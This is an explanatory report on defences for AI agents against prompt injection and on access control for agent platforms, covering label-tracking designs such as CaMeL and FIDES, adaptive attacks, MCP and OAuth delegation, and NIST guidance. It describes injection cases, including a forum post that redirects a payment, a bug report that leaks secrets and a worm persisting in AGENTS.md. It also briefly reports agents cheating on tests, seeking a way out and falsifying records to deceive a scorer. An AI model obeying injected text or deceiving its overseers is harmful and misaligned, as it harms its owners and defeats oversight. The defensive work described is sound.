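Anything in a language model's context window can affect its output. It is hard to work out which words affected a given answer, so the software that tracks where text came from assumes that all of them did. Once a model has read one untrusted forum post, the software treats everything the model writes afterwards in that session as untrusted.

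Labels can protect secrets in a similar way, by listing who may read each item. Anything derived from two items is readable only by people on both lists. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose agent answers his email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software will not send it to Marco without asking.

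Before each tool call, a program outside the model checks the labels against a fixed rule. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two rules that they think cover most cases. The first allows a call only if the model decided on it in a trusted context. The second allows the agent to send data only to people who may already read it. Actions with serious consequences must satisfy the first rule, while a tool that sends data may satisfy either. An attacker who controls the agent's decisions can therefore still make it send messages, but only to people already allowed to read them.

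### A forum post that changes a bank account

Suppose an allotment society owes a seed supplier £180. The society's agent looks up the supplier on a gardening forum and finds a post that claims to give the supplier's new bank account. The agent writes a summary for a second agent that makes payments.

| Item | Derived from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Treasurer's instruction to pay this month's bills | Nothing else | Trusted |
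| Society's record of the £180 debt | Nothing else | Trusted |
| Forum post with the new account number | Nothing else | Untrusted |
| Summary with the amount and the account number | The record and the post | Untrusted |
| Payment request | The instruction and the summary | Untrusted |

The society lets the payment tool run only on trusted requests. The software blocks this one and asks the treasurer, who can compare the account number with an old invoice. The block works even if neither agent becomes suspicious and nobody knows whether the post is true. It would also stop the payment if the supplier really had changed banks.

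Now suppose the society pays a bookkeeping firm to handle its bills, and the firm uses its own agent. The society's agent sends the firm the same summary in a signed message. The society's software allows this because its rule covers only payments. The firm's software confirms that the message came from a client and labels it trusted, since clients may order payments, and the firm's agent then pays the wrong account.

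The label was lost because it was in the society's software, not in the summary's text. The firm could label all its clients' messages untrusted, but then it would have to ask a person about every payment, and the clients hired the firm to avoid that work.

### The Dual LLM pattern

One untrusted item can make an agent useless for the rest of a session, because the rules then block every sensitive tool. To avoid this, Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern in 2023, which splits the work between two language models. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

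A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Its results go into named variables. The privileged model sees only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool, and an ordinary program then replaces the name with the contents. For example, the quarantined model might find an email address in a document and store it as VAR1. The privileged model can then ask a tool to send a message to VAR1 without seeing the address.

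OpenClaw's recommended reader agent also has no tools, but the main agent reads its summary, which can still contain an injected instruction. Under the Dual LLM pattern, the privileged model never reads the summary.

An attacker can still choose what goes into the variable. In Willison's example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address and the document's name are in the notes of a meeting. An instruction hidden in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model would then follow its plan correctly and send the document to the attacker.

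### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, addresses this problem by tracking each value separately. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short computer program before the system reads any untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the program and tags each value with its source. In the example of Bob's document, a policy could require the address to come from the user's own contacts. The tag would show that the address came from the meeting notes, so the interpreter would refuse to send the message.

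*AgentDojo*, a benchmark of realistic office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks, is the usual test for these designs. Kolluri and colleagues report that CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks because their rules also block harmless actions. In return, both systems offer a guarantee that holds as long as the labels and policies are right. CaMeL's plan also cannot depend on what a tool returns. For example, an agent told to do whatever is on today's to-do list can't write its plan in advance, because it hasn't seen the list.

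The guarantee comes from the structure of the system, so it doesn't depend on how well a model resists attacks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses agents of this type mathematically by comparing each one with a reference version that follows the same plan and differs only in the answers to its queries. An injection can change an answer, but it can't add a tool call to the plan. In one tagged example, the security result holds whatever answers the quarantined model gives. However, the agent's reply in that example is based on private notes, so the software blocks it even when there is no attack.

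### FIDES

FIDES uses the same two-model structure but hides less. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's label with the conversation's current label. It puts the result in a variable only if adding it would make the conversation less trusted. In a list of emails, for instance, the model might see the dates but get variables in place of the subjects and messages.

Each hidden value is stored in a variable, which the main model can pass to a tool, query through a quarantined model, or open. Opening the variable makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the rules then block sensitive tools.

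Costa and colleagues also describe a compromise for tasks where the plan depends on hidden text. Suppose a user wants the agent to create a calendar entry if an email asks for a meeting. The quarantined model can return a yes or a no, which FIDES labels as untrusted but limited to one bit. A policy might accept such an answer, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into it. The attacker can still turn a no into a yes, so the compromise is suitable only when a wrong answer would do little harm. (The AgentDojo experiments did not include this feature.)

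#### Security on AgentDojo

The researchers combined AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with its 36 attacks in four simulated environments, using GPT-4o. After removing misjudged cases, they counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent. FIDES allowed none with its policy checks on and 21 with them off, about the same as a defence that removes unneeded tools at the start of a task.

AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES. The researchers reached zero by reviewing such cases across all the agents they tested and excluding attacks that the software had blocked, messages that the policy allowed, and changes to text that didn't alter the agent's plan. An owner might consider some of the excluded cases harmful. The researchers also labelled a data field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels relied on knowing in advance where the attacks would be.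 The experiment is good evidence that the rules work when the labels are right, but it does not test whether developers would label their own data correctly.

#### Tasks completed

| AgentDojo environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
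| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent with the same checks. It completed about 34 points fewer than an agent with no checks. Some of the failures occurred because GPT-4o mixed up variable names and made wrong or unnecessary tool calls. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES's success rate in the travel environment rose from 41% to 68%. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

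However, a better model can't recover all the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. A program that checks only where text came from can't distinguish an honest bill from a forged one.

### Counting the approvals as well as the failures

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that such comparisons exaggerate how much label checks reduce task completion. In many products, an agent without label checks asks a person to approve every action that could do harm. It completes more tasks partly because the comparisons assume someone is always available to say yes. They propose measuring the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals each, and the total number of approvals needed for the tasks it completes. On AgentDojo, even simple label checks reduced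 that total by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

This is a fair argument about products that ask for approval. It applies less well to an agent like OpenClaw, which by default runs commands on its owner's machine without asking, so label checks would interrupt the owner more often.

Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, an improved version of FIDES that gives the model information about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without approvals than FIDES did, and it reduced the approvals needed by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no approvals on a second benchmark, WASP, but WASP contains only tasks where the plan doesn't depend on untrusted data.

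Part of the saving comes from letting a person endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can declare the email trusted once, and the agent then does all ten. But a user who misses a hidden instruction in the email has approved that too. None of the fifteen people who reviewed altered README files identified an attack, so endorsement could be a weak point. Approving the ten actions separately gives the user ten chances to notice something odd, though people who approve things all day tend to stop reading them.

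### What the labels leave unprotected

Labels can't prevent false information in data the rules allow an agent to use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. Text hidden in a calendar entry can't change the recipient or add a second email, but it can change the schedule's contents. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. If the library booking agents had used FIDES, a summary with the wrong closing time could still have reached the group's members, provided the rules allowed such messages.

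The choice of trusted sources matters just as much. FIDES assumes that tool descriptions and system messages are trustworthy. Poisoned tool descriptions exploit that assumption, and so would a hostile skill or AGENTS.md file if the software loaded it as part of the system prompt. An instruction in one of these places would be labeled trusted, so the rules would let it trigger sensitive tool calls. Labels therefore protect an agent much better against forum posts than against the packages its owner installs.

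AgentWorm combines the two problems. An infected agent copies a stranger's message into AGENTS.md and loads it as guidance in the next session. Unless the software saves a label with the text recording where it came from, the message will come back as trusted. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, a program that saves these labels when text goes into an agent's memory or storage and restores them when the agent reads the text again. It also looks for cases where untrusted text influenced a decision without appearing in the result.

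NeuroTaint's developers tested it on 400 scenarios of their own across 20 agent frameworks. It found about 94% of the real flows, and about 92% of the flows it reported were real. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. NeuroTaint examines records after the agent has acted, so it can explain an incident but not prevent it. FIDES's low score doesn't show that attacks would get past its rules, since a system that errs on the side of blocking will report many flows that don't matter.

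FIDES also doesn't stop observers from inferring private information from an agent's choices. If an agent books a clinic appointment only when a private file mentions an illness, anyone who sees the booking learns something about the file. Costa and colleagues decided not to prevent this, because doing so would keep an agent that had read anything private from using almost any tool with visible effects.

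Finally, labels are designed for cases where outsiders mislead an agent. FIDES assumes that the main model is trustworthy. If an agent decides to cheat on a test without reading anyone's suggestion, its context is still trusted, so a rule against untrusted influence wouldn't stop it. Such rules might have slowed the spread of methods on OpenAI's message board, but they probably wouldn't have slowed the first agents' attempts to find a way out.

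### Defences that depend on the model's judgement

Most agents rely on simpler defenses, such as training the model to resist injected instructions, adding warnings to the prompt, or filtering for suspicious text. These methods don't restrict the tasks an agent can do, but they can fail if an attacker finds the right wording.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, adapted their attacks to each defence. They used automatic methods that improved each prompt based on earlier results, and held a contest with more than 500 human participants. For most of the defences, the originally reported success rate for attackers was near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of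 the time against most of them.

Two of the defences show that fixed tests can be misleading. One, spotlighting, marks parts of the text so that the model can distinguish the user's instructions from outside data. The other repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also found that training models on known attacks didn't reliably protect them against new ones.

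The attackers in these tests had plenty of computing power and, in some tests, access to the model's internal workings. A person posting on a forum would usually have less of both. But an attacker needs to find a working prompt only once and can then use it on every agent with the same model and defence. The warning that stopped the attack in *Mind Viruses* held against more than 150 variants, which is encouraging, but a determined attacker could run a much larger search.

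Newer models resist attacks better. In the 2026 contest described earlier, attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, reports that success rates keep falling but aren't zero. But the contest figures are averages over many attempts, and an attacker who can reuse a successful prompt cares more about how often the best prompt works. Willison, in *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta*, argues that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade", because an adversary will look for the remaining 1%.

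The trifecta in his title is access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak secrets, and he recommends removing one of them, usually the last. His argument is right for actions where an owner can't accept even one failure. Filters and training are still worth having for cases that labels don't block, such as a false claim in a summary.

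### From research to products

Google has adopted part of the two-model idea in Chrome. In December 2025, it announced a "User Alignment Critic" for Chrome's agent, as Gülen (2025) reported in *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents*. Google describes the critic as a separate Gemini model, partly inspired by the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only a description of the agent's proposed action, and can veto actions that don't fit the user's goal.

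This makes the critic harder to attack, because a hostile web page can reach it only through the proposed action. But the critic is still a language model making a judgement, so it can't offer CaMeL's guarantee. Chrome's main agent also uses spotlighting and training on known attacks, two of the approaches that Nasr and colleagues had defeated. Google acknowledges that the main model remains vulnerable to injection, which is why it added further layers.

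Microsoft has released FIDES as an experimental option in Agent Framework, its software for building agents. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), published on 20 May, announced the release and describes an agent that reads a hostile bug report in a public code repository. The model follows the report's instructions and opens a file of secrets, which the software labels private. Although the attacker has fooled the model, when the agent tries to post the secrets as a public comment, the software blocks the call or asks a person to approve it.

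A rule that checks only for secrets would still let the agent post other text the attacker chose. In Google's repository, a public comment with no secrets was enough to start a more powerful agent. The tool that posts comments therefore also needs a rule about untrusted influence.

According to the May announcement, the software treats a tool's output as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. Microsoft's documentation gives a safer default of untrusted and public, and describes it as failing closed. That description is accurate for injected instructions but not for secrets. If an unlabelled tool reads payroll records, the software will treat the records as public, and the rule against leaks won't protect them.

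GitHub uses a related method for agents that work on code repositories. Its integrity filter removes text from less trusted authors before it reaches the model. According to GitHub, filtering depends on the author's relationship to the project and whether the project has already accepted the text into its main code. Project owners choose the minimum level of trust. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* suggests a strict setting for agents that update documentation, and a looser one that excludes only anonymous first-time accounts.

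Removing text is simple and leaves nothing for the model to misinterpret, but an agent that sorts strangers' bug reports can't use the strict setting. The filter also relies on who posted the text. Google's adk-bot was a collaborator, so its comments would probably have passed a strict filter even when they repeated an outsider's words. To catch that, the software would have to track the text from the outsider's pull request into the bot's comment.

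Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes a case where tracking the source of text would have helped. On 6 July 2026, Noma Security disclosed GitLost, a demonstration in which a public bug report steered an agent that could read private repositories and post public comments. Microsoft proposes a rule that an agent may not post publicly after reading both untrusted and private text.

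### Sending the label with the message

A label has to travel between programs to be useful for agents that work together. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, describes provenance as a link from the source of a piece of data, through each change, to the action that uses it. Most systems so far keep that record inside one agent's software.

MCP lets programs attach extra information to a tool call or its result, and Microsoft has built a prototype that puts labels there. Programs that support the labels can use them to apply their rules, while older programs ignore them and work as before. GitHub's MCP server can now label text from public repositories as untrusted and public, and text from private ones as trusted and private. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has experimental support for the labels but doesn't yet cover all tools or other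 MCP servers. Microsoft says it will work with the MCP community on a proposal to add labels to the protocol.

GitHub's rule is easy to apply but can be wrong. A private repository may contain text that an employee's agent copied from a public website, and the copy would count as trusted.

Organisations also have to decide whether to believe each other's labels. An attacker who runs an MCP server can label its output trusted. A signature would show who vouches for the label, but not whether they are honest or mean the same thing by "trusted" as the recipient does. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. Labels would also need agreed meanings.

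A cautious recipient could accept warnings from anyone but assurances only from partners it has reason to rely on. If the allotment society's summary arrived labelled "untrusted", the bookkeeping firm could stop the payment and ask the treasurer without first deciding how far to trust the society's software, since a false warning would lead only to an unnecessary phone call. If the summary were labelled "trusted", the firm would need to know how the society had assigned the label. A missing label would be the hardest case, because most messages between organisations don't have one, and the firm would have to either query nearly all of them or accept some that began as a stranger's forum post.

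## Access control for platforms where agents interact

Information-flow labels can show that a payment request began as a stranger's forum post. A platform also needs access control, meaning rules about which agents may post, send messages or request payments. These rules still hold when an agent obeys a hostile post, as long as software outside the model enforces them.

Suppose a beekeepers' association runs a forum where its 150 members' agents exchange notes on hive inspections. An agent can also ask to borrow the association's honey extractor, for which its member pays a deposit.

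### Permissions for a beekeepers' forum

The forum has five roles. Owners are members of the association, and each agent belongs to one owner. Readers are visitors or their agents. Moderators are volunteers. The service, which books the extractor, is a program with no language model. Nobody can do anything unless a rule allows it, and the table lists everything the rules allow.

| Role | Read | Post | Edit | Message | Call tools |
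|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Public posts and own agent's messages | No | Own agent's posts | No | Can approve a booking |
| Agent | Public posts and messages sent to it | Under its own name | Its own posts | Agents whose owners have agreed | Can view the extractor calendar and request a booking |
| Reader | Public posts | No | No | No | No |
| Moderator | Public posts and reported messages | Notices | Can hide posts but not reword them | Owners | No |
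| Service | Approved booking requests | No | No | Confirmations to owners | Can make approved bookings |

Moderators can't reword posts. If they could, anyone who stole a moderator's account could put hostile text into a popular post, which Wiz showed was possible on Moltbook. The service can't read posts, so no post can influence it directly.

The association should enforce the table's permissions in the database, where Moltbook's rules were missing. If only the website's code checked permissions, a script could bypass them by querying the database directly. Denying access by default also makes mistakes easier to notice. If a developer adds a new database table and forgets its rules, nobody can use it, and somebody soon complains. If access were open by default, the new table would work normally while exposing its data, so the mistake could go unnoticed. Database hosts such as Supabase also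 issue an administrator's key that bypasses these rules, so the association must keep that key on its own server, away from browsers and agents.

### Identities, tokens and revocation

Each agent needs its own identity, because the forum can't apply different rules to agents that share a login, as many of OpenAI's agents did in Artifactory. Reid and colleagues describe a related failure: investigators find the agent at fault but can't trace it to a responsible person. This can happen when agents share an account, when one agent serves several people without recording whose task it is doing, or when nobody has linked the agent to an owner. An agent that serves several people may also reveal one person's secrets to another. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, even with explicit privacy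 instructions.

When an agent logs in, the forum gives it a token, which is a long random string, and stores only the token's hash. The forum hashes the token sent with each request and looks for a match. Someone who copies the table of hashes can't use them to log in or feasibly work out the tokens. Hashing doesn't help against an attacker who can also change the table, since the attacker could make up a token and put its hash next to any agent's name. The database rules therefore also have to prevent unauthorized changes to the hashes.

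Kirk recommends that agents get short-lived tokens from an intermediary and don't keep passwords or API keys in plain-text configuration files, where malicious software can find them. Each token lasts an hour and covers only what its agent needs. If an agent only reads posts, for example, its token can't be used to send messages. A thief who steals a token at a random moment has half an hour to use it, on average.

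The intermediary then becomes a target. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) finalised guidance in September on protecting tokens from theft and forgery. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes a case NIST cites, in which foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. Short token lifetimes don't stop this kind of attack, because the attacker can make new tokens.

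An agent that has obeyed a hostile post still has a valid token and can get another, so its owner or a moderator has to revoke its access. A forum with 150 members is small enough to look up every token in its own table, and deleting an agent's entry blocks its next request. Many larger services use signed tokens that a server can verify without a lookup. These are faster to check, but a revoked token keeps working until it expires unless every server also checks a list of revoked tokens.

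Reid and colleagues add that revocation must interrupt a task already under way. Stopping an agent should also stop any helper agents it launched, which might otherwise keep running without supervision. The forum can do this by recording which token each new token came from, then deleting the agent's token along with all tokens that came from it.

### Leaked secrets, floods of posts and silent edits

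Before the forum stores a post or message, a program searches it for strings that look like passwords or keys. If it finds one, the forum rejects the message and tells the owner to replace the secret. This would probably have caught the OpenAI keys in Moltbook's private messages, because those keys have a recognisable format. Scanning after storage is too late, because another agent may already have read the message and a backup may contain it. The scanner will still miss a password that looks like an ordinary word, or a key that an agent has split across two messages.

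Rate limits should apply to owners rather than accounts, because an attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. If each owner's agents can make ten posts an hour between them, the forum can receive at most 1,500 posts an hour, far fewer than some spam campaigns on Moltbook produced in a minute. A limit would also slow a worm like AgentWorm but wouldn't stop it, because a single message can infect every agent that reads it.

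The forum also keeps every version of a post and shows readers when it was last edited. An owner's approval and other agents' votes apply to only one version, so an edited post needs new approval and new votes. This addresses the flaw that let strangers rewrite popular posts on Moltbook.

A record of who created what can also prevent honest mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment called the AI Village, in which agents from several companies were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked for the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people kept telling them it wasn't real. A note on the file that Sonnet had created it without a source would have given the others a reason to doubt the list, though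 they might have ignored the note as they ignored the people.

### Separating reading from acting

On the beekeepers' forum, an agent that reads posts can't book the extractor directly. It fills in a form with the member's name, a date and the deposit. The service makes the booking after the owner approves the form.

Reid and colleagues call forms like this structured handoffs and rank them among the most useful controls they examined. In their example, a chatbot asks a booking agent in plain English for a flight to Sydney but omits the departure city. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the booking agent would have found the departure field empty and asked. The beekeepers' form also improves security because an attacker can't fit an instruction into a date or an amount, though the attacker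 might still influence which date the agent enters.

Not every action needs this much separation. An agent could leak secrets if it has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. A beekeeper's agent has all three if it reads public posts and its owner's messages and can write to other agents. To prevent leaks by blocking what the agent sends, the owner has to block public posts, web links and any other way out as well as messages, since even a link's address can contain stolen data.

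Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, covers harmful actions as well as leaks. It concerns three properties of an agent:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an agent may do at most two of three things in one session. These are processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with a fresh context window, its actions must be supervised by a person or validated by some other reliable check.

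However, an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. An agent that reads posts and sends messages but has no private data complies with the rule, yet it can pass on a worm or follow instructions in a post to upvote content. The beekeepers' booking form is useful for the same reason, since a hostile post could cause an agent to waste a member's deposit without access to private data.

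Applying either test to agents one at a time can also miss a dangerous combination of agents. In Costello's ServiceNow attack, one agent read the hostile ticket and recruited another agent that had the tools to copy the confidential ticket. Owners should therefore apply the tests to the whole group of agents that can ask each other for help.

#### Agents that need all three

The main objection to both tests is that useful agents often need all three properties. An email assistant has to read strangers' messages, know its owner's plans and send replies. O'Reilly, whom Kirk quotes, argues that breaking down the usual limits between applications is OpenClaw's "entire value proposition". This is a fair point about general assistants, but it applies less to agents with narrower jobs. For example, a beekeeper loses little if the agent that reads the forum can't spend money.

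When an agent does need all three, the usual safeguard is human approval. This works best for actions that are rare, hard to undo and easy to judge, such as a booking for a stated date and price. How well it works also depends on how many requests each person receives. If each of the 150 agents made four requests a day and each request took two minutes to check, a single moderator would need 20 hours a day. If the requests went to the agents' owners instead, each owner would spend eight minutes a day.

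In August 2026, NIST also warned that frequent approval requests lead people to click without checking, as they do with repeated login prompts, according to the Japanese news report *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* from @IT. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and letting software approve low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. They also recommend adding known bad requests to see whether reviewers catch them. That test would help the association identify owners who approve bookings without checking, since an owner who approves every booking may simply have an agent that makes good requests.

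NIST's post describes an alternative called a flight plan, in which a person approves the limits of a task in advance and software stops the agent if it exceeds them. A beekeeper might approve one booking in June with a deposit of up to £40. This replaces several approvals with one, but the person has to predict what the task will need, and the agent can still make a bad decision within the limits.

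### Delegation that can only reduce authority

A flight plan can fail if an agent passes its full authority to every agent that helps it. Reid and colleagues recommend reducing authority at each handoff, so that each agent receives only the permissions it needs for its part of the task. If P is the set of actions the sender's token allows and R is the set requested for the recipient, the new token allows only

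P ∩ R

that is, the actions in both sets. The new spending limit can't exceed the sender's, and the new token can't expire later.

Suppose a member called Nadia uses three agents, Clover, Heather and Thyme, to book the extractor. It costs £25 on weekdays and £40 on Saturdays.

1. At 9:00, Nadia approves one booking in advance. The forum gives Clover a token that can read the calendar and make one booking for up to £40. It expires at 17:00.
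2. Clover asks Heather to find a weekday and book it. The forum gives Heather a token that can read the calendar and make one booking for up to £25. It expires at 12:00.
3. Heather asks Thyme to list the free weekdays. The forum gives Thyme a token that can only read the calendar. It expires at 9:30.
4. Thyme finds a note in the calendar, written by an attacker, that tells agents to book Saturday. Thyme asks the service for Saturday, and the service refuses because Thyme's token can't make bookings.
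5. Thyme reports to Heather that Nadia wants Saturday. Heather requests it, and the service refuses because £40 is above Heather's limit.

The service would have accepted Heather's request if the note had named a weekday. Giving Thyme less authority limits what it can do directly, but Thyme's report can still affect how Heather uses its own greater authority. Nadia could lose at most £25 in this way, whereas passing on Clover's full authority would have put £40 at risk.

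The forum also has to count bookings across all three tokens. Otherwise Clover and Heather could each make one booking, and Nadia would pay for two. Before each booking, the service should check that Nadia hasn't withdrawn her approval. Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking permission at every privileged action, especially after a handoff or a delay, because it may have changed since the task began.

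### OAuth, MCP and the Agent2Agent protocol

The association can use OAuth instead of designing its own login system. The owner logs in to an authorisation server and consents, and the server gives the agent a token that lists its permissions, called scopes.

MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows a desktop assistant as it fetches a document from a company's file store:

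1. The assistant asks for the document without a token. The file store refuses and tells it where to find the right authorisation server.
2. The assistant asks that server for a token and names the file store as the place where it will use it.
3. The user logs in and consents, and the server issues the token.
4. The assistant repeats its request with the token. The file store checks that the token is valid, is meant for the file store and covers the request.

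The check on where a token is meant to be used prevents a malicious service that receives a token from using it elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the 28 July revision, also forbids a server from forwarding an agent's token to another service. The server must get its own token for that request.

#### What MCP leaves open

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, so a server can follow MCP without requiring a login. The rules also don't cover MCP servers that connect directly to an agent on the same computer. These servers take credentials from the computer's own settings. The specification recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't set a maximum lifetime.

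The rules for requesting extra permissions can increase an agent's authority during a task. If a token doesn't cover an action, the server names the missing scope, and the agent can request a new token. The specification recommends that this request include the agent's earlier scopes, so the agent doesn't lose permissions it still needs. An agent that starts by reading files and later needs to delete one can therefore end up with a token for both. This is convenient for long tasks, but it conflicts with the principle of giving an agent only the permissions its current step needs.

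Tran warns that a hijacked post can lead an agent to ask its owner to authorise new tools. The owner sees a genuine request from their own agent. Dissanayaka points out that OAuth records consent once, while the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the owner never imagined. OAuth leaves it to the agent's software to check whether the owner still wants the action.

Access is even harder to control in longer chains of agents. An OAuth extension called token exchange can record that one agent is acting for another and list earlier agents in the chain. But services must base their access decisions on the current agent and treat the earlier ones as information only. The extension also doesn't require permissions to shrink at each step. *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a May blog post on tianpan.co, reports that companies have had to improvise and describes an open request for MCP to support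 token exchange. The authorisation page in MCP's July revision doesn't list token exchange among the standards it uses.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six authorisation improvements in this revision of MCP and stresses that none is a new concept. This helps companies that already run OAuth, because their staff know how it works. It also means the improvements fix known weaknesses in how programs exchange tokens, and don't help when someone deceives an agent that has a valid token.

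#### What Agent2Agent leaves open

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, lets agents give each other tasks. Each agent publishes a card that lists its address, its skills and the login methods it accepts, which can include OAuth. Another agent gets the credentials it needs separately and sends them with each request. The receiving agent's software must check who is calling, but its operator decides what that caller may do.

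A2A therefore gives Clover and Heather a common way to exchange a task, even if different companies built them. It doesn't automatically reduce Heather's authority or show whether the task began with a stranger's note. The association would have to add both safeguards, along with its permission table, spending limits and approval rules.

### The state of NIST's and OWASP's guidance

NIST is working on guidance for identifying agents and controlling what they may do. It began in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the paper proposes a demonstration of agent identity in businesses, leading to a practical guide. NIST received more than 600 responses. In a post on 27 August that drew on them, it warned that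 many of the problems with agents have troubled identity systems for decades.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post published on 27 October by Booth and three colleagues (2026), sets out ten design principles. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity and be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try.

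The principles also call for a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter. The beekeepers' forum should add one and store it where agents have no write access. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their records to deceive a scorer, so an agent's account of its actions isn't reliable evidence.

The principles aren't yet a standard that a platform can be tested against. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten, and plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers before it publishes the practice guide. In November 2026, the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave its status as "Soliciting Comments". (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI", because of an executive order in September.)

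Long chains of agents are one of the gaps. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, reports that NIST treats a chain in which agent A starts agent B and B calls agent C as an open question. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* explains that OAuth can represent one party acting for another, but responsibility and permissions can become unclear when a third joins. Clover, Heather and Thyme already form such a chain, so the association can't wait for NIST if it wants to allow handoffs now.

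The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* in December 2025. The list starts with attacks that change an agent's goal and also includes tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents. Reid and colleagues still recommended this edition in August 2026. The list helps developers check for missing protections, but the beekeepers can't use it to decide how much to let an agent spend.

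### Who can apply the controls

The association can apply these controls to its forum, but it may have no power over the agents that use the forum. In a framework published by Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the rules that all the interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who runs the agents | Why they trust each other | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
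| Singular governance | One organisation | It knows where each agent came from | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under shared rules | An agreement or a mediator connects them | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared framework for all |
| Open environment | Anyone, with no central authority | They verify each other, or don't trust each other at all | Each organisation for its own agents, and collective action for the rest |

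If the association runs all 150 agents, it can choose their tools, sandbox them and stop them all. If members bring their own agents, it can make sandboxes a condition of joining, but it has to rely on members to comply, though it can still remove an agent from the forum. If the forum admits anyone, a banned owner can return under another name unless registration requires something that is hard to obtain twice.

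Moltbook is difficult to place in this framework. Its terms of service are shared rules set by a central party, which suggests a federation. But most of its registered agents have no verified human owner, so nobody can be held to the rules for those accounts. Moltbook can still enforce permissions in its own database, but it can't control what agents do on their owners' computers after reading a post.

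Organisations have less practical experience with the two wider tiers. Reid and colleagues consulted companies including insurers, banks and online marketplaces, and found that few deliberately connect their agents to each other. They had not yet seen a company use explicit protocols to connect agents across several business functions. Many of the controls for federations and open environments are therefore proposals that few organisations have tested in daily use.

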